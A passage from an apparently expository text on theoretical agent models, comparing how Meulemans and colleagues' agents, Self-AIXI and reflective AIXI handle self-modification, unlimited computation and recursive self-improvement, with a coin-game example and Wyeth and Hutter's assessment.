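These agents can represent themselves, but most still can't properly represent being changed. When the agents of Meulemans and colleagues plan as far ahead as possible, they predict percepts with their mixture but replace their predicted actions with the policy that earns the most. They therefore assume they will still be free to choose later. In the coin game, an agent that planned like this could accept the three-dollar offer to install the rule that always guesses zero, because it would expect to guess well afterwards.

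Self-AIXI is better suited to this case because it uses predictions of its own actions. If its model of itself includes the effect of the new rule, it values the offer at eight dollars and refuses it. But it has to know this effect before it installs such a rule for the first time. The convergence theorems describe what an agent learns in the long run, and a rule that lasts for the rest of the game gives it only one chance to learn.

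Unlimited computation is a more basic obstacle. The Gödel machine in the earlier example gained by installing a subroutine that halved the time its solver needed for each task. Reflective AIXI would gain nothing from such a subroutine, because in the theory it calculates every action instantly. It has no reason to look for a faster algorithm, to decide which calculation to do next, or to rely on a successor that can think further ahead. It also avoids the problem that Löb's theorem raises, because it queries the oracle to find out what another agent will do and never has to trust that agent's proofs.

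Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, but they consider its unlimited computation a serious limitation and its treatment of recursive self-improvement an open question. Its limit computability doesn't help here, because an algorithm that eventually gets close to the right action doesn't show how to get there sooner, which is the main thing an agent with limited time would want from rewriting itself.
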